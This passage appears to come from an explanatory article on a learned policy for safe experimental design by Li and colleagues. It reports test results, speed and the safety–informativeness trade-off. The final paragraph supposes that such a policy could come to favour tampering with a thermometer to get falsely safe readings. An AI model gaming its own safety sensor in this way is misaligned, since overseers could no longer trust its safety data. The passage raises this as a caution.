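Li and colleagues tested the policy on five problems, including data from a real engine, where about half of the settings would have exceeded the temperature limit. More than 95% of the policy's choices were safe on every problem. The models built from its data were about as accurate as those from the standard method, though slightly worse on two problems. The policy was 10 to 600 times faster than the methods that recalculated each choice. In a simulation of a high-pressure fluid system, it needed less than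 0.1 seconds per choice, while a fast conventional method needed about 8.4 seconds.

These are test results, and the method has no theoretical guarantee of safety. Li and colleagues reply that other methods' guarantees usually depend on well-chosen settings that are rarely available in practice. A safe share of 95% still means that five out of 100 measurements are unsafe. That may be acceptable for an engine that briefly runs too hot, but not for patients in a drug trial.

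A stricter setting makes the data less informative. When Li and colleagues set γ to zero, safety dominated the training, and the policy made safer choices but collected data that produced less accurate models. They measured accuracy only at safe points, so the results do not show how well the models predict outcomes beyond the limit.

The safety term removes much of the benefit of choosing a design that looks dangerous, but the policy can still gain from planning ahead. Each safety reading can show that more designs are safe, so the policy benefits from finding out where the safety limit is. This is useful as long as the readings are genuine. If some design could make the thermometer read too low, and the model treated those readings as genuine, the same objective could favour tampering with the thermometer.
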